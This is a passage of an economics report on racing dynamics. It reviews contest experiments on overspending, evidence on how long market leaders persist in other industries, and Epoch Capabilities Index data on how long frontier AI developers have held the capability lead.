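Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on the Tullock lottery in 1989. Pairs of players competed for $8. In equilibrium, each would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely although everyone was in the same position. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found significant overspending in 28. It ranged from 10% to 256% above the equilibrium, with a median of 72%. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) still described overspending as the common finding.

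At the median rate of overspending, two players would spend 86% of the prize between them instead of half. Four would spend 129% of it, so they would lose money on average. Players did lose money on average in several of the experiments. Overspending gets worse as the number of players grows, as an experiment by Lim and colleagues in Sheremeta's review shows. The last column below is calculated from the overspending rates in that experiment.

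| Players | Overspending | Total spending in equilibrium | Total spending in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 50% of the prize | 65% of the prize |
| 4 | 61% | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 230% | 89% | 293% |

The median of 72% depends on how researchers set up the contest. Sheremeta used the differences between the 30 experiments to estimate that two players whose budgets equal the prize, and who meet a new opponent each time, will overspend by about 22%. Larger budgets went with more overspending. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisited the same data in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* and report that overspending first rises with the budget and then falls.

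The type of contest also matters. People overspend in all-pay auctions too, though less reliably with only two players. In Lazear–Rosen tournaments, average effort is close to what theory predicts, as Bull, Schotter and Weigelt first reported in 1987. One possible reason is that a player who makes no effort in a tournament can still win by luck, whereas one who spends nothing in a lottery or an all-pay auction is almost certain to lose. Another is that the cost of effort usually rises more steeply in tournaments. An AI race might therefore produce less overspending than the lottery experiments suggest if luck matters a lot and each extra point of capability costs more than the last.

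### Why people overspend

Mistakes explain part of it. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. The probability of spending x is proportional to e^(π(x)/μ), where π(x) is the expected profit and μ measures how error-prone people are. Players behave as in standard theory when μ is close to zero, and pick any amount in their budget with nearly equal probability when μ is very large.

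Sheremeta tested whether the size of the budget affects overspending by changing only the budget. Four players competed for 120 points, so the equilibrium was for each to spend 22.5. Players with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0, slightly less than the equilibrium. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. This suggests that some of the overspending came from larger budgets giving people more room to spend too much by mistake. The two experiments in the review that found no significant overspending also had low spending limits. However, Sheremeta's results don't prove that people chose at random, and a larger budget also makes players richer, which might make them more willing to spend.

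Players also lose fairly little by overspending. If the other three players each spend 22.5 points, a player who does the same expects a profit of 7.5. Spending 17.5 more reduces that profit by 2.8 points, while spending 17.5 less reduces it by 4.2, so a player unsure of the best amount loses less by aiming high.

Wrong guesses about the rival are a less likely cause of overspending. In Millner and Pratt's contest, a player who expects the rival to spend $2 should also spend $2. One who expects $3 should spend about $1.90, and one who expects $1 should spend about $1.83, so either mistake would lead a player to spend less than $2. People also overspend when they can see what their rival has already spent.

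Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for 120 points, Sheremeta asked the players to compete for a prize of zero. More than 40% spent money on it, although he had told them they would have to pay and would receive nothing. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, but the correlation was a modest 0.31. Some of that correlation may reflect confusion, since a person who misunderstands one contest may well misunderstand the other.

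People may also care about earning more than their rival. Suppose that each player in a two-player contest values a one-dollar loss to the rival as much as a 72-cent gain of their own. Winning is then worth 1.72 times the prize, because it also denies the prize to the rival. Both players spend 72% more than they would if they cared only about their own earnings, which matches the median overspending in the experiments. The same calculation applies to executives at AI companies if they care about beating one particular competitor, although their shareholders may not care about this.

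### Who tries harder in a race

Race experiments also test how people respond to being ahead or behind. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and effort rises as the gap narrows, and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and effort mostly didn't change with the gap as predicted. The race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened, so players who fell behind did not give up as the theory predicts. Players who were level invested more near the finish, but this may only reflect a general tendency, which Zizzo could not explain, to invest more after making more progress.

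Breitmoser and colleagues got a result more favourable to leaders in races that offered many prizes and had no fixed end. In most versions, one player settled into a lasting lead whatever theory predicted, so the follower must eventually have done too little to catch up. The players also responded much less to small rule changes than theory predicted. An earlier draft, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo's *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), also reports that investment was highest when the rivals were close. The three researchers thought that a dislike of losing to a rival had little to do with this. A quantal response model explained it better, because people who sometimes make mistakes don't switch strategies abruptly when the rules change slightly.

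Kassab and Xie (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on when followers quit, in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. They recruited 94 people in Montreal, who each played ten two-player races, for a total of 470 races. The first player to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could invest nothing, pay 0.2 units for one point or pay 0.8 units for two. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. A player who invested nothing lacked the "absorptive capacity" to learn from the rival.

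Kassab and Xie let players see each other's progress and varied the starting positions between races, so that some players began level and others two or four points ahead or behind. As in Fudenberg and colleagues' race with steps, level players should both make the high effort, and a follower at least two points behind should quit, leaving the leader to take cheap single steps.

Tied players invested the most, and leaders invested more than followers. In the longer races, average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.65 for tied players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who began ahead won about 95% of the time, but followers didn't quit as soon as they should have.

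| Gap at the start of the round | Followers who invested nothing | Followers who made the high effort | Leaders who made the high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |
| Prediction for all three gaps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At gaps of five points or more, followers invested nothing about 94% of the time. So followers did get discouraged, but gradually and later than theory predicts. While followers kept investing, leaders also kept paying for the expensive double steps to protect a nearly safe lead.

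The size of the gap between players affected how much they wasted less than theory predicts. When players began a long race level, their combined earnings were 27% below what the best joint plan would have earned, compared with a predicted loss of 38%. When one player began two points ahead, they lost 20%, though theory predicts no loss because the follower should never start. With a four-point head start, they lost 14%.

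Experience made followers give up sooner. Half of the sessions ran short races before long ones, and the other half did the reverse. Followers' average effort fell in both, from 0.97 to 0.59 and from 1.10 to 0.95. Some of their early persistence was apparently a mistake they learned to avoid. An AI developer has far fewer chances to learn, because each new generation of models takes months to develop, and the competitors and technology change in the meantime.

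Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more after a round in which they had learned from each other, and interpret this as a sign that spillovers encourage research. This is weak evidence, because players learned from each other only when both had invested. The same pattern would appear if people who invested in one round simply tended to invest in the next.

Silipo ran a race experiment, which Kassab and Xie describe, in which players could also cooperate. Players who started level cooperated more often than those who started unequal, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. Agreements between AI developers to slow down could break down in the same way if one developer comes to believe that a decisive lead is close, though developers have less reason to defect at any particular moment if the race has no finish.

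### Competition between level and unequal pairs

Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz tested the step-by-step model of innovation in a laboratory experiment in 2018. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, the experimenters varied how strongly firms competed in the product market, the players' relative positions and how long the players could expect the game to last. Stronger competition significantly increased research by firms that were level and reduced research by firms that were behind, as the model predicts.

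In the British patent data, innovation could itself change how competitive an industry was. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers control competition, so the change in effort must be a response to it. The experiment can't establish whether real followers earn as little from catching up as the theory assumes. Two developers with equally good AI models may both make money if their customers have different tastes, and catching up is then worth more than it was to the players in the experiment.

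### Golfers and a superstar

Discouragement can also appear when people do real work instead of choosing a number. In a 2012 experiment, David Gill and Victoria Prowse let one person see a rival's performance on a task before starting it. People tried less hard after seeing a good result.

Jennifer Brown looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Quitters Never Win* (2011), a study of professional golf. She compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who was then far better than anyone else. In a first round of roughly 70 strokes, skilled golfers took about 0.2 more when Woods played, and the effect disappeared when he was in poor form. She concluded that they tried less hard because they had little chance of winning.

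Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined the evidence and disputed her statistical method and her conclusion. Woods chose which tournaments to enter, and those tournaments had different courses and fields of players from the ones he skipped. A difference of 0.2 strokes is small enough that the result can depend on how a researcher adjusts for this. The golf study is therefore weak support for discouragement, and the main evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where experimenters can assign positions.

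### From a five-dollar prize to an AI developer

The players in these experiments, mostly students, risk very little. In Kassab and Xie's long races, a follower who began two points behind and chose the high effort level in every round lost at most one Canadian dollar. A player might accept that loss for the fun of the chase, but a board of directors presumably wouldn't spend $10 billion for the same reason. Larger stakes should reduce careless mistakes, but they may not reduce the wish to win, and a company's managers are spending mostly other people's money.

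Experimenters also tell players what the prize is worth. AI developers have to guess, and those who guess highest are likely to spend the most. As a group, developers could then overspend even if none makes a strategic mistake. This cause of overspending is absent from contests with a known prize. But some spending that looks excessive in the laboratory would be worthwhile if the prize grew with investment or if second place also earned revenue.

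The largest difference from AI development may be that the players never have to raise money. A follower in the laboratory can keep investing as long as the rules allow, while an AI developer that falls behind must persuade investors that it can recover. If investors lose confidence early, followers will quit sooner than the players in Montreal did, and leads will last longer. If investors are enthusiastic, developers are more like Sheremeta's players with the larger budget, who spent 40% more than the others on the same prize.

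Investors may not drive out companies that overspend if they judge companies against each other. If one of Millner and Pratt's players spends $3.44, which is 72% too much, and the other spends the correct $2, the first wins 63% of the time and expects a profit of $1.62, while the second expects $0.94. Each would expect $2 if neither overspent. An investor comparing the two would still prefer the one that overspends, because overspending reduces its rival's profit more than its own.

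The percentages therefore don't apply to AI, but the effects of position in the race may. The experiments by Breitmoser and colleagues and by Kassab and Xie had quite different rules, but in both, effort was highest between close rivals. Kassab and Xie's followers also kept trying when they were so far behind that, in theory, they should have quit. This is a reason to doubt that a small lead in AI would make a well-funded rival give up.

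## How long leaders lasted in other industries

Economists and business researchers have followed real companies for decades, long enough to see whether a leader keeps its customers or its profits. A laboratory race ends within minutes, so it can't show this. The researchers have mostly had to judge leadership by market share or profit, because few industries have anything like AI benchmarks.

### How long market leaders stay first

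Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, searched archives for the leading brand in 125 product categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the kind of product. Leads lasted longer than average in food and household supplies and shorter in clothing and durable goods. They were also less secure in more recent eras. Brands that lost the lead very rarely regained it, although the data would not show a brand that lost and regained it between two of the seven years.

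When a lead lasts this long, extending it adds fairly little to its value. A leader has about a 0.5% chance of losing its lead each month if the half-life is 12 years, and about a 0.1% chance if it is 52 years. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a lead that earns an extra $100 million a month is worth $6.8 billion with the shorter half-life and $9 billion with the longer one. The second lead is worth only a third more, although its half-life is more than four times as long, because profits several decades away add almost nothing to its present value.

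*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2007) found that Japanese manufacturing leaders kept their position for 20 years on average, counting from 1975. In *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, Sutton (2004) complained that economists had argued for a generation about whether market leadership lasts long without a benchmark to judge it by. Without one, followers of the historian Alfred Chandler could call 20 years long and credit the leaders' superior abilities, while followers of Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that innovation keeps overturning established firms, could call it short.

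Sutton compares how long market leaders last with how long they would last by luck alone. If two people bet a dollar on each toss of a fair coin, one usually stays ahead for longer stretches than most people expect, because a player who is $20 behind needs a lucky run to draw level. Similarly, if two equally capable firms gain and lose customers at random, one may lead for decades.

To test this, Sutton collected the market shares of the main firms in 45 Japanese industries between 1974 and 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers, which can change the market leader overnight, were rare there. Large firms' shares moved by more percentage points than small firms' shares, but by less in proportion to their size. The swings of a firm with 40% of the market were about twice as large as those of a firm with 10%. He then used each industry's actual swings to simulate how often the second-largest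 firm would overtake the leader by luck alone.

| Years after the start | Leaders overtaken by the second firm | Number predicted by luck | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Most of the overtaking happened early, probably because close rivals passed the leaders quickly and the others were too far behind. After 15 years, 34 of the 45 leaders had never fallen behind their original closest rival. By chance alone, about 30 would have stayed ahead. This difference is within the range expected by chance, but for two of the four starting dates Sutton tried, the number of leaders overtaken was below that range.

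Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level at some point. If only luck mattered, half of these pairs should have changed places again in the second half of the remaining years. Only five did, and chance would produce five or fewer about 5% of the time. The published version, *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), concludes that leadership lasted longer than the benchmark predicts in at least some industries.

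Staying first for 15 years is therefore weak evidence that a leader has a special advantage. But Sutton's benchmark takes the size of yearly swings in market share as given, and those swings are small when customers rarely change supplier. A lead that lasts decades because of switching costs can therefore still count as luck in his simulations.

### Similar industries with different histories

The individual industries Sutton studied show how hard it is to predict which leaders will last. Over the period, electronic cash registers replaced older machines, and networks of linked computers then replaced the electronic ones. Market shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers also introduced new products very quickly, and one manufacturer's 1990 brochure listed scores of varieties. Yet their market shares hardly moved, because rivals immediately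 copied anything that sold well.

New products in the beer industry sometimes gave a brewer a lasting advantage and sometimes did not. In the late 1970s, brewers competed with oddly shaped bottles and cans, and no one gained much. In the 1980s, the fourth-largest brewer, Asahi, introduced Asahi Dry. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. The market leader, Kirin, eventually launched Kirin Dry, but it sold less than Asahi's beer for the next decade. A market leader can thus protect its position by copying a rival's product, if it does so in time.

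Fast technical progress didn't always displace the leaders either. In photocopiers, an innovative firm rose from third place to overtake the leader, but the two then shared first place for 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms innovated more and took customers from everyone else. Sutton doubted that anyone could have predicted these differences from facts about the industries in 1974. The differences depended partly on managers' beliefs about their rivals' ideas, which outsiders can't observe.

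### Profits, and the companies missing from the data

Economists have studied the persistence of profits separately from that of market share. Dennis Mueller began this line of research in the 1970s. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), he followed nearly 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Researchers in this tradition often describe how far a company's rate of return lies above the average with the equation

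next year's excess return = a + b × this year's excess return

Here b is the share of this year's excess that carries over to next year, and a is the part that the company earns every year. Suppose a is 2 percentage points and b is 0.5. A company that starts 8 points above average will be 6 above after one year, 5 after two and 4.5 after three, and will settle at 4, half its original advantage. High returns at Mueller's companies also moved towards the average without reaching it.

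In a 2002 study, Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli examined 6,772 American companies in 40 industries from the early 1970s to 1997. Only about 5% performed significantly better than others in their industry for ten years or more, and fewer than 0.5% did so for 20 years. They later reported in *Schumpeter's ghost* that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain. InformIT's *Persistent Winning and Losing* similarly reports that about 3% of the 1,000 largest American companies consistently outperformed their industry between 1992 and 2002.

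Other estimates are much longer. The researcher Wibbens modelled 4,000 American firms over three decades and found that competitive advantages last 18 years on average, according to INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018). His model includes resources such as good planning and the ability to innovate, which help firms get more out of their other resources.

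The two kinds of result needn't conflict, because a firm can stop being exceptional long before its advantage is gone. Suppose a company's return starts 10 points above average and the excess shrinks by one eighteenth each year. If a researcher counts only companies at least 8 points above average, this one drops out after four years, but it still has half its original advantage after 12. An AI developer could likewise stop being among the most profitable companies and still earn more than its rivals.

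Many of these samples also suffer from survivor bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that survived. Mueller's sample included only companies that survived until 1972, so it left out firms that went bankrupt or sold themselves to a competitor. Such a sample can make success look more durable than it was.

The bias is especially serious for pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product. Studies of existing businesses had suggested that pioneers typically kept around 30% of their market. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis suspected that these studies left out failed pioneers, so they used old publications to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), they reported that 47% of pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had a market share of 10%, and only 11% of pioneers still led their market.

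A survey that covers only surviving pioneers can greatly overstate the average pioneer's market share. If 47 of 100 pioneers fail and the other 53 have an average share of 19%, the survey will report 19%, although the average for all 100 is 10%. The survey may also count the wrong firms as pioneers, because a successful company can easily come to believe that it was first. Chux disposable nappies, for example, were on sale years before Pampers, which many people think of as the original.

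Golder and Tellis found that early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after pioneers but did much better in the long run. Being first to release a capability may therefore be worth less than winning many customers slightly later.

The studies of market leaders avoid the simplest form of survivor bias because they start with the leaders and follow them forward, but another form may remain. Sutton could build long, consistent records for only 45 industries, partly because his source sometimes changed how it covered an industry. If the missing industries were the ones that technology had transformed most, his sample makes leadership look more secure than it was.

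### Races between known rivals

Broad samples show how long firms stayed ahead, but not whether their rivals tried to catch them. Josh Lerner examined this among disk-drive makers from 1971 to 1988 in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), and found that firms behind the leader were the most likely to innovate. Thompson and Kuhn think his result supports Reinganum's theory that an established firm holds back because a new product would replace profits it already earns.

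In the Montreal experiment, by contrast, leaders worked harder than followers. One likely reason is that the players had no existing product to protect. They earned nothing until somebody won, whereas the leading disk-drive makers already had customers paying for current drives.

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found little sign of racing among drug companies. Their paper *Racing to Invest?* (1994) used internal records of what ten large firms spent on particular research programmes. If the firms had been racing, each should have reacted strongly to its rivals' spending, either by speeding up or by giving up. But once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for events that affected every firm, such as a scientific discovery, one firm's spending was only weakly related to another's.

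They also found that a firm's research tended to be more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that the firms learned from each other. A patent race should have had the opposite effect, because a rival's success would leave less to discover. Drug patents are unusually strong, but several drugs can treat the same disease, so one firm's patent doesn't close the whole market. The weak relationship is not conclusive, because some firms may have sped up in response to a rival while others slowed down, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

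Thompson and Kuhn identified races across the whole American patent system. They searched millions of documents for cases in which an examiner refused part of an application because an earlier one already described the same invention. They counted a pair as a race if the second application arrived within 18 months of the first, while the first was normally still secret. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent that included a technique for identifying events in the heart. Pacesetter applied for an overlapping one eight months later. Both received patents, but Pacesetter's covered less than it had asked for.

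Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms may both win more races and do more research afterwards. Thompson and Kuhn therefore used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. They looked only at pairs of applications filed within six months of each other, where a lawyer's illness might decide who came first. The winning and losing firms had similar revenues, assets and numbers of employees. The 100 firms with the most patents won and lost about as often as they would have by chance.

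Winning a patent race made a firm 11% more likely to do follow-on research and raised the total amount of such research by 14%. Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on research by counting a firm's later patents that cited the one from the race. Losers moved further from the original invention than winners did, often because they had to "invent around" the winner's patent, as Thompson told MIT Sloan. But winning had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profit. Large firms take part in so many races that their wins and losses nearly balance.

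Of the losers, 67% still received a narrower patent. Thompson and Kuhn said in a 2019 presentation that the winner gets more than the losers in practice, although in theory it gets everything.

A 14% increase is modest feedback from being ahead, though the true figure may be larger. The calculation covers only races in which both firms received a patent, so it leaves out losers that abandoned their applications and firms that gave up before applying. The study therefore can't test whether followers quit early, because those that did left no application to find.

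### What would have happened otherwise

Economists can use a structural model to estimate what a leader would have done without its old products or its main rival. They work out what buyers want and what firms' costs are from prices, sales and product launches, assuming that firms pursue their own profit. They then change one feature of the market and calculate how the firms would have behaved. The answer, called a counterfactual, is only as reliable as the model.

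Mitsuru Igami used this method to explain why established disk-drive makers were slower than new ones to switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), which covers 1981 to 1998, he weighed three influences. An established firm had a reason to wait, because new drives would take sales from its old ones, and a reason to hurry, because moving early could discourage rivals. Its cost of adopting the new technology could also be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

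Suppose a 3.5-inch drive would earn any firm $80 million a year but would cost an established firm $40 million a year in lost sales of older drives. Developing the drive would cost the established firm $100 million and a newcomer $150 million. The established firm would need two and a half years to recover its money and the newcomer less than two, so the established firm has more reason to wait even though it can develop the drive for less.

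Igami found that established firms had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move before their rivals. He calculated that if they had ignored the lost sales of their old drives, the gap in innovation between them and newcomers would have been at least 57% smaller. Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* had made the same industry a famous example of how well-run companies miss a new technology. If Igami is right, much of the delay was a sensible choice to protect existing profits.

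Old products had the opposite effect on Intel. Computer processors last for years, so Intel's new chips have to compete with the ones it has already sold. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon included this in a model of the processor market from 1993 to 2004, when Intel's main rival was Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), they calculated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but that Intel's higher prices would have left buyers worse off by $12 billion a year.

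A monopolist that makes durable goods has to innovate because it otherwise runs out of customers. It can also charge more for each improvement than it could if it had a rival. Suppose a new Intel chip is worth $60 more to a computer owner than the old one, and production costs are negligible. Without a rival, Intel can charge $60 for the upgrade. If AMD offers a chip worth $40 more than the old one and will sell it for almost nothing, Intel can charge only $20, a third as much.

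Goettler and Gordon also calculated what would have happened if AMD could have sold to only part of the market. Buyers did best when Intel had about 40% of the market to itself, because faster innovation eventually outweighed the higher prices. This result depends heavily on the model's estimate of how strongly Intel responds to higher profits, and no one can check the result against a real market without AMD.

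The disk-drive makers were still earning money from old drives, which held them back. Intel had already been paid for its old chips, so it lost no money by replacing them. AI developers resemble the disk-drive makers in this respect because they mostly charge by the month or by the token, so a customer who moves to a new model stops paying for the old one.

### Conditions for lasting leadership

The broad samples offer some evidence that exclusive rights and economies of scale help leaders last. Kato and Honjo found that Japanese market leaders lasted longer in industries where the law allowed cartels, in which competitors agree to limit competition, and in industries that needed a lot of capital. The capital finding may be due to large firms spreading the cost of factories over more sales, but expensive factories also keep newcomers out even when larger firms don't have lower unit costs.

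The evidence on switching costs is less direct, because none of the broad studies measured them. Shoppers can change food brands very easily, yet leading food brands kept their lead for longer than average. Habit, advertising or access to shops may protect a leader as effectively as any formal obstacle to switching.

Leaders tended to lose their position sooner in industries that spent heavily on research, faced many imports or had unstable demand. A new generation of products gives rivals a chance to overtake the leader, especially if the leader delays its own to protect its existing products. But in photocopiers and calculators, the same firms led through rapid technical change. Imitation shortens any advantage from a particular invention, and its effect on market share depends on who copies whom.

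| Condition | Effect on leadership in other industries | What researchers can check in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights | Lengthened it where the law allowed cartels; patents gave race winners a modest advantage | Whether a developer can legally stop rivals from selling an equivalent model |
| Switching costs | Probably lengthened it, but the broad studies didn't measure them | How much spending customers move when a better or cheaper model appears |
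| Scale economies | Probably lengthened it in industries that needed a lot of capital | Whether developers with more sales have lower costs per token |
| New product generations | Often shortened it, as in cash registers and disk drives | How often a new release changes which developer is ahead |
| Imitation | Shortened an inventor's advantage but could protect a market leader | How many months rivals need to match a new capability |

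Outsiders can at least partly check all five for AI, using public benchmarks, prices, usage data and company accounts. They can't observe what managers believe about their rivals, which Sutton thought was decisive in the beer market. The record is also still too short to estimate with much confidence what a leading AI developer would have done without its closest competitor.

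## How long AI capability leads last

AI researchers can measure a lead directly by testing the models, so they can tell almost to the day when one model overtook another. The most useful record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The index predicts a model's score on each benchmark by applying the logit formula to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the results at once. Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is 150 and its scale, s, is 5. A model at 150 gets 50% and one at 153 gets 65%. But a model at 165 gets 95% and one at 168 gets 97%, so a benchmark that both models have nearly mastered does little to show which is better. *A Rosetta Stone for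 AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the method uses no information about dates or compute. The paper can therefore use the scores to measure progress without having assumed any.

### Models and companies

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but also calls GPT-4 an outlier. Faster progress probably explains only part of the change. The top score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, but the median stay in first place was only a seventh as long as GPT-4's.

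In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The table below groups the leaders by company, using Epoch AI's list of record-setting models as of 1 September 2026.

| In first place from | Company | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
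| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | at least 84 |

First place moved between companies nine times. From 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI held it for 668 of 831 days (80%), Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. Epoch's earlier count dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days sooner, which hardly changes these shares.

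The number of times the lead changed company depends on how one treats 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the September list, Opus 4.6 never led, because it scores 155.0 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1. In the edition that Epoch used for its count of 17 leaders, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro but not GPT-5.3 Codex. On those scores, Anthropic could have led for a few hours at most, which would add two changes of company but no days in the lead. GPT-5.5 Pro was also still ahead of Claude Fable 5 in that edition. Both lists contain 17 leaders, but probably not the same 17.

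A model's time in first place shows how soon its developer needs a new one to keep selling the best product. Customers who insist on the best model have to buy from the same company for as long as that company stays first, even if it replaces the model. When o3-pro replaced o3, OpenAI had to pay for another model but did not lose first place to a rival. Release schedules also affect how long each model leads, because a developer that splits one large improvement into three releases will seem to have had three short leads.

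The closest measure of a capability lead is how long other companies take to match a model. In the September list, they took a median of 90 days to match the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro. If a lead initially earns an extra $100 million a month and has a half-life of three months, it is worth about $480 million. That is roughly half what it would be worth with the shorter of PitchBook's two half-lives. OpenAI's last three periods in first place each lasted six to seven months, but OpenAI needed ten models to sustain them.

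### Turning points into months

Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier analysis put the pace since April 2024 at about 15. At either rate, a 3-point lead equals about two and a half months. Before April 2024, when the record rose by about 8 points a year, the same lead equaled four and a half months. In eight of the nine cases where the lead passed to another company, the new leader beat the old one by less than 3 points. The exception was o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

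This conversion assumes that a follower improves at the same steady pace as the record, so it is reasonable on average but predicts the length of a particular lead poorly. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the best rival model was 7.5 points behind, or about six months at the usual pace. Google passed o1 after three and a half months, with a reasoning model of its own. When o3 came out, it led Google's model by 2.4 points, or two months at the usual pace, yet no other company beat it for seven months.

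### How reliable the rankings are

Most of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are 0.8 points apart, but their 90% intervals (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9) are each about six points wide, equivalent to about five months of progress.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have already changed order twice on Epoch's index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 to 160. A later edition put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the September edition put Fable 5 back in front. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

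Near misses can also make a lead look much longer than it was. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 in July 2025. If it had scored slightly higher, other companies would have matched o3 in under three months instead of seven.

Comparing the separate intervals for two models' scores exaggerates the doubt about which model is ahead. For example, if a benchmark is easier than Epoch thinks, both models' scores may be wrong in the same direction, which doesn't affect their order. In November 2026, Epoch adopted a Bayesian version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

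Which model leads can depend on the benchmarks used. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its index. Within days, it replaced one of the index's benchmarks with a newer version and added another benchmark. Both models scored 53 points on the revised index.

Public rankings also omit models that a developer has built but not released. Epoch dates o3's publication to December 2024, four months before customers could use it. If the December version was already as good as the one OpenAI released in April, Google's 16-day lead in the spring of 2025 was only over the models OpenAI had on sale. OpenAI would then have led continuously from September 2024 to November 2025. Anthropic may also have had a lead that the rankings don't show, since Epoch's data include an early preview of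 its Claude Mythos model but no score for it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge for a capability that isn't available for free. These models used to take longer to catch up. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

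Epoch AI at first estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. The difference arises partly because the record rose faster than usual in early 2026, and partly because progress comes in jumps. Suppose an open-weight model scores 150.5. The first closed model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which scored 153. The open-weight model is therefore further behind in points than the time since November would suggest.

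The measured lag also depends on the index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On the September ECI list, GLM-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older.

Open-weight models do worse on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag at six to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

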